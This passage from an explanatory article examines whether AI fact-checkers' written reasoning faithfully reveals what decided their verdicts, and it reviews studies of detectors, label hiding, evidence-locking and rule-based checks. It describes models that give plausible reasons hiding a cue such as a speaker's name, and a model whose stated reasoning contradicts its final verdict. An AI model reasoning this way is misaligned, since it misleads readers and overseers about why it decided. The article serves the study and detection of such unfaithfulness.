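If the name did change the verdict, the trace would be more likely to reveal this than an ordinary model's chain of thought. But rates like the 75% that Young found for R1 are probably too optimistic here, because the hints in those tests stated the answer. "Posted by a senator" contains no verdict, so the model has to infer which verdict it supports, and Gema and colleagues' models disclosed inferred cues less often than stated ones. A rating attached to a search result would probably appear in the trace even less often, and the published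 justification might contain neither.

Running the 200-claim audit described earlier on an open reasoning model would take few resources, and it would test these predictions if someone read both the trace and the justification for each verdict that changed.

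## What a fact-checker's reasoning can and cannot be trusted for

Until someone runs that audit on a working fact-checker, people will be reading explanations that may omit whatever decided the verdict. How much this matters depends on whether they use the explanations to check individual statements against the evidence, to understand why the checker gave its verdict, or to look for signs of bias.

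### Three uses of the same four steps

Suppose a checker refutes the crime claim and writes the usual four steps, but the senator's name was what produced the verdict.

A reader can still find 412 and 618 in the police statistics, divide one by the other and compare the result with 2. The division is correct whatever caused the verdict, so the reader has a good reason to think the claim is false and could defend that conclusion without mentioning the checker. But readers can check only what the trace states. If the evidence also included a later revision of the 2019 count to 309, a trace that left it out could pass every check.

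The same text is misleading as an account of how the checker reached its verdict. Someone who believes it will expect the checker to switch to "supported" if the 2023 count rises to 830, to treat a student's claim like a senator's, and to repeat the division when the next claim is about burglaries. If the name produced the verdict, they cannot rely on any of these expectations. Developers repairing a checker depend on such an account to find which step went wrong.

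Looking for bias requires less. The trace doesn't have to describe the whole route to the verdict, but it does have to name the cue when the cue mattered. A trace that gives the senator's party as a reason is a useful alarm, even though models sometimes mention labels that don't affect them. A trace that gives no such reason is weak reassurance. In the invented audit of 200 claims, the label changed about 26 verdicts, and four traces gave the senator as a reason. If those four belong to the 26 and no other trace cites the senator:

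- Chance that the label changed a verdict, before reading the trace: 26 / 200 = 13%
- The same chance after reading a trace that doesn't cite the senator: 22 / 196 = 11%

### Can a tool spot one unfaithful trace?

Truncation and corruption tests produce averages over many traces, but a reader usually has only one. Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods for detecting whether a single trace is unfaithful, using traces their two experts had labelled. Two were simple baselines, one of them random guessing. Five edited the reasoning or the question and observed the effect on the answer, two used the model's probabilities, and two asked another language model to judge the text.

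The table shows some of the results on TruthfulQA, whose questions about common misconceptions come closest to claim verification. The F1 score combines the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 42.7 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 34.8 |
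| Planted mistake | 60.7 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| Early answer | 52.6 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 49.1 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 46.9 |
| LLM judge, step by step | 67.3 | 59.6 | 53.4 | 38.8 |
| LLM judge, whole trace | 69.7 | 76.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) reused the collection in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* and counted 109 unfaithful traces among the 389 from TruthfulQA. A tool that flagged every trace as unfaithful would therefore score about 44 overall, as good as many of the editing tests.

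The LLM judges did best, but their F1 scores fell to about 50 on the two stronger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning. Another possible reason is that those models produced fewer unfaithful traces, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. The judges also had an advantage because they look for the same visible flaws as the experts who labelled the traces. Like those experts, they would probably miss a senator's influence on a trace with correct arithmetic.

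Unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) splits the same collection by whether the answer was correct and scores each method by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, where .5 is guessing. GPT-4o-mini, judging the traces without seeing the correct answers, scored .830 when the answer was right and .679 when it was wrong. Three of the automatic measures scored .63 to .67 on right answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong ones.

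Knowing whether the answer was wrong was enough to score .696, higher than any automatic measure. But someone reading a fact-check doesn't know whether its verdict is wrong, and wrong verdicts are the ones they most need help with. In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) had wrong answers. The counts that Shen and colleagues published give 204 of 389 (52%), so it is less certain that unfaithful traces are concentrated among wrong answers. The experts may also have known which answers were wrong when they labelled the reasoning.

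One common measure of faithfulness removes each step in turn and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign that the trace is faithful. It scored .349, so it usually ranked the unfaithful trace as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues think this is because a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing. A fact-checker is especially likely to do so, since the police figures stay in the prompt after someone deletes the division from the trace.

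### Reading a trace through another model's activity

Wang and colleagues tried to improve on judging the text with a detector called VERITAS. It works in four steps:

1. Feed the question and the finished trace into a model with downloadable weights and record the model's internal activity as it processes them.
2. Translate that activity into words, for each layer of the model and each fifth of the trace.
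3. Compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find the words that distinguish them. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly associated with faithful traces.
4. Train a simple classifier on how strongly these words appear in a new trace, where they appear and how they change.

VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy across five datasets of .749 with one model and .737 with another, where .5 is guessing. The best competing methods averaged .655 and .644. On TruthfulQA, VERITAS scored .768 and .773. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one part of Shen and colleagues' collection and tested it on another, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy, which leaves a balanced accuracy of about .64. That percentage makes the result sound better than it is, because random guessing would keep about 69%.

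The method also doesn't record the computation that produced most of the traces. Ten models wrote the traces in one dataset and four wrote the rest, but Wang and colleagues recorded the activity of the same two models reading all of them. VERITAS is easier to apply because it needs only the text of a trace, but it can't reveal an influence that left no sign in that text.

The detector's best scores, .852 and .884, came from a dataset in which every answer followed a misleading hint. It had to separate traces that acknowledged the hint from traces that didn't, which a careful reader could also do. When a fact-checker's trace doesn't mention the senator, the reader has the harder task of working out whether the senator influenced it.

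Even if VERITAS did as well on that problem as it did on TruthfulQA, it would mainly help to choose traces for closer inspection. In the 200-claim audit, 22 traces hide the label's influence. A detector that classifies 77% of each kind correctly would flag 17 of them, along with 41 of the other 178. About 3 in 10 flags would be right, and about 4% of the unflagged traces would still hide the label's influence. Rerunning the claim with a different speaker is simpler and tests the influence directly.

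### Hiding the labels

A developer can also design the checker so that less depends on the trace being faithful. The simplest measure is to remove the speaker's name, the source ratings and the user's opinion from the prompt before the model gives its verdict, so that they can't affect the verdict directly.

Nobody appears to have measured how much hiding the labels helps a fact-checker. The nearest evidence comes from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which had five small open models judge pairs of summaries. Most tests used two paraphrases with the same content, so a good judge would call a tie. With the labels hidden, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never called one, though they split their choices fairly evenly, at worst about 55 to 45. Hiding the labels removed one influence, but the judges still gave reasons for arbitrary choices.

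For a fact-checker, hiding labels leaves several other influences in place:

- The claim may reveal its speaker, as in "When I was governor, crime halved".
- The evidence may name its publisher.
- The model may lean towards "refuted" on alarming claims whoever makes them.
- The passages have to appear in some order.

The order of the passages may change verdicts too. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, removed a step that sorts passages by relevance. On AVeriTeC, 99 of 100 claims kept the same passages, but 31 had them in a different order, and accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. Some of this is random variation, since 20 of 293 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated their basic setup with identical prompts.

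Hiding labels also removes some relevant information, such as the claim's date, and may hide the fact that a passage comes from a parody site. A developer could give the model the date from the start and the source ratings only after its verdict is final, when it reports its confidence.

### Locking the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues' own remedy is Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge collect its evidence before it states a preference:

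1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passage behind every note. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores, gives a verdict and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

In one test, the researchers first gave the judges false labels that swapped the two summaries' origins, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76–85% of cases, depending on the model. Telling judges to consider the four criteria before deciding barely helped, as they still changed their verdicts in 76–82% of cases. With Proof-Before-Preference, the rate was 5–22%.

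In another test, they padded one summary with redundant text, which moved direct verdicts towards that summary by 4–11 percentage points. Telling the judge to consider the criteria raised the shift to 9–14 points, while locking the notes reduced it to 2 points or less. In this experiment, asking for reasons was therefore not enough, and the benefit came from fixing the quotations before the verdict.

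Some of the stability comes from ties, which judges using Proof-Before-Preference called in 82–94% of the pairs when the labels were hidden. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, and it leaves little reason for revision. The equivalent for a fact-checker would be to answer "not enough information" more often, which is less useful when the evidence contains both police figures. The results also have no margins of error, and the judges were small models that compared summaries instead of checking claims.

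The procedure does not prevent selective quotation, because the prompt includes the labels while the judge writes its notes. On the crime claim, the lock would probably exclude "Police records miss many crimes", since no passage contains that statement. But if the evidence included both the police figures and a victim survey that showed a sharper rise, a senator's name could still affect which of them the model quotes, making its notes one-sided even though they are accurate and fixed.

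### Withholding verdicts that lack a matching passage

A program can check the model's output without another model. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the model returns a verdict and marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence level. If the model answers "refuted" but has marked no passage as refuting the claim with a confidence of at least 0.6, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information". Another rule does the same when "supported" comes with a report that the evidence covers too little of the claim. A third rule applies when the model has marked passages in opposite directions but its verdict doesn't reflect the conflict, or when the verdict is that the evidence conflicts but the model has marked no such passages. For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who made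 the statement and when.

This is direct evidence on claim verification. The researchers ran a nine-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and an adversarial version of FEVER, using small collections of evidence that almost always contained what the model needed. The rules withheld 24 verdicts. (The rule about coverage never applied.)

| Rule | Verdicts withheld | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
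|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting passages | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Check of who said what | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the rules made almost no net difference. On AVeriTeC's real claims, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a checker would get by always answering "refuted". Most of the loss came from the check on who said what. The program even applied this check to a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states", because it mistook "states" for a verb of speaking.

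The effect on accuracy also depends on the model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence and applied the other three rules together, without that check. The change in the number of correct verdicts ranged from a gain of 4 to a loss of 15. The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims.

The rules did reveal a kind of error that readers can catch. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The model found the passage that contradicts this, marked it as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch but could only withhold the verdict.

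Among the claims that wrongly ended as "not enough information" despite complete evidence, five followed this pattern, and in all five the written reasoning had reached the right verdict. In 27 cases from the ten-model comparison, every passage the model had marked with confidence contradicted its verdict, and in 19 of those the marks agreed with the reference verdict. A reader who follows the reasoning instead of the label would often do better in such cases, even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

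The rules can't catch a bias that affects the marks as well as the verdict. Suppose the senator's name leads the model to answer "supported" and to mark the police statistics as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.8. The verdict then has a matching passage, and the program accepts it. The rules also can't make an inference that the model misses. In four AVeriTeC cases, the model had the evidence but didn't take the last step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. A model with that weakness could read 412 and 618 and still answer "not enough information".

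### Checking every step

The matching-passage rule accepts the model's own opinion of what a passage shows. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, instead verify the written reasoning one step at a time. Their method turns the supplied facts and each step into simple logical statements. It estimates which facts the model relied on for each step by changing the facts and observing the effect. A logic solver, a program that works out whether statements follow from one another, then checks the steps together with a language model. Each step gets three scores:

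- Groundedness: whether all the supplied facts together support the step
- Validity: whether the facts that the model relied on support it
- Utility: whether the step helps to reach the answer

A reasoning step can be grounded without being valid. Suppose the model writes "618 is 1.5 times 412" but would have written the same thing whatever the 2019 figure was. The step is grounded, because the police table supports it, but not valid, because the model didn't use the 412. Methods that only compare the text with the evidence would miss this.

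Pramanik and colleagues report that, on three question-answering datasets, NSF-CoT outperformed both tests that edit the reasoning and methods that monitor the model's behaviour. None of the datasets tests claim verification, although answering from supplied facts is a similar task. In a fact-checker, the method would probably reject "Police records miss many crimes" as ungrounded. It would have more difficulty with "The claim is broadly accurate", since no logical rule determines how close to twice the original a figure must be to count as "doubled".

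It also does not solve the central problem. All four steps of the crime trace could follow from the police figures, and the model could have used those figures to write them, even if the senator's name decided the verdict. The method estimates the influence of facts about the claim. To detect the senator's influence, an auditor would have to include "posted by a senator" among those facts and estimate its effect on both the steps and the verdict.

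### Sound reasons that differ from an expert's

A trace that passes such checks may still differ greatly from a professional's reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* compares explanations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B with expert reviews for 84 false health claims. Each claim misrepresents a real scientific study, and the models received both the claim and the full study.

The researchers converted each explanation into a graph that runs from the claim through the study's setting and findings to the premise that exposes the error, and finally to the type of error. An explanation that identified several errors produced several paths. A model's path matched the expert's if both named the same type of error and their parts were close enough in meaning. The researchers then reviewed the unmatched paths and accepted a path if the study supported it, it was relevant to the claim, and it was enough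 to justify the verdict.

| Model | False claims it called incorrect (%) | Paths that matched the expert's (%) | Paths accepted in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 19.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4 | 10.2 | 80.3 |

Between 80% and 87% of the paths were acceptable, although at most a fifth matched the expert's. In one case, the expert's only objection to a claim about hydroxychloroquine was that it generalized too hastily. The model made the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant findings. The study supported this second objection. A reader can accept reasoning that differs from an expert's, as long as the source supports it. The last two columns cover only explanations that came with the right verdict, so Claude's high score doesn't account for the many false claims it failed to reject.

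The acceptance rates are approximate. One researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation, rechecked the paths that had failed the comparison with the study. This increased the share counted as supported, by 5 to 19 percentage points for most models and by more for Qwen. The three tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency.

An acceptable reasoning path is not necessarily a faithful one. In the same paper, the models called more of the claims incorrect when they relied only on their training than when they were given the study. Without the study, the rates were 84.9% for GPT-5, 76.6% for Claude and 82.1% for Qwen. The models may have remembered the published fact-checks, or they may have tended to answer "incorrect", which is always right when every claim is false. If a model already had its verdict from memory, an explanation based on the study could be sound without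 being the reason for that verdict.

### What readers do with the reasons

Reasoning that can be checked protects people only if they check it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a GPT-5.1 chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot searched the web, opened with a verdict and gave reasons with at least three sources. One version used left-leaning outlets and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust in each study.

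| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it, even though they could see the chatbot's reasons and links and ask unlimited follow-up questions. Their trust changed less when the chatbot endorsed a false headline, but this may reflect general scepticism about such headlines rather than errors they had found in the reasoning. The study didn't test verdicts without reasons, so it can't show whether the explanations made wrong verdicts more or less persuasive. The chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time.

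When a rule replaces a correct "supported" with "not enough information", some readers may take that as a reason to doubt a true claim. In the first study, the answer "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, although it had no such effect in the second.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's justifications help people judge its answers. Nineteen undergraduates decided whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped. These students were good at mathematics and could work out the problems themselves. A reader who can't check a claim independently might benefit more, or might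 be easier to mislead.

For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with language models, whose ratings agreed moderately with the students'. A rater that accepts every answer looks accurate if most answers are correct, so they divided the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the justification. Their score is the rater's accuracy after seeing the justification, averaged across the four groups, so guessing scores .5.

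On TruthfulQA, the justifications of three small models scored .64 to .69. Rewriting them to be more formal, more structured or simpler changed the scores by −.014 to +.026. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their justifications tended to score lower, mainly because raters caught fewer of their errors. This fits Shen and colleagues' suspicion that better models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning.

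Zhu and colleagues did improve the scores by adding information from outside the model. They split each justification into factual statements, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and inserted a note beside any statement Claude found wrong or couldn't verify. The scores rose by .026 to .069 on TruthfulQA and by .045 to .086 on general knowledge questions. The gains are modest and were measured with language-model raters, so the method still needs testing with human readers of real fact-checks.

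A fact-checker could use the same design. In the version of the crime trace that ended in "supported", the numbers 412 and 618 would pass, and a note would mark "Police records miss many crimes" as unsupported by the evidence. The reader could then see that the verdict rests on that remark, and calculate from the two figures that violent crime did not double. The notes would not show that the senator's name had prompted the remark.
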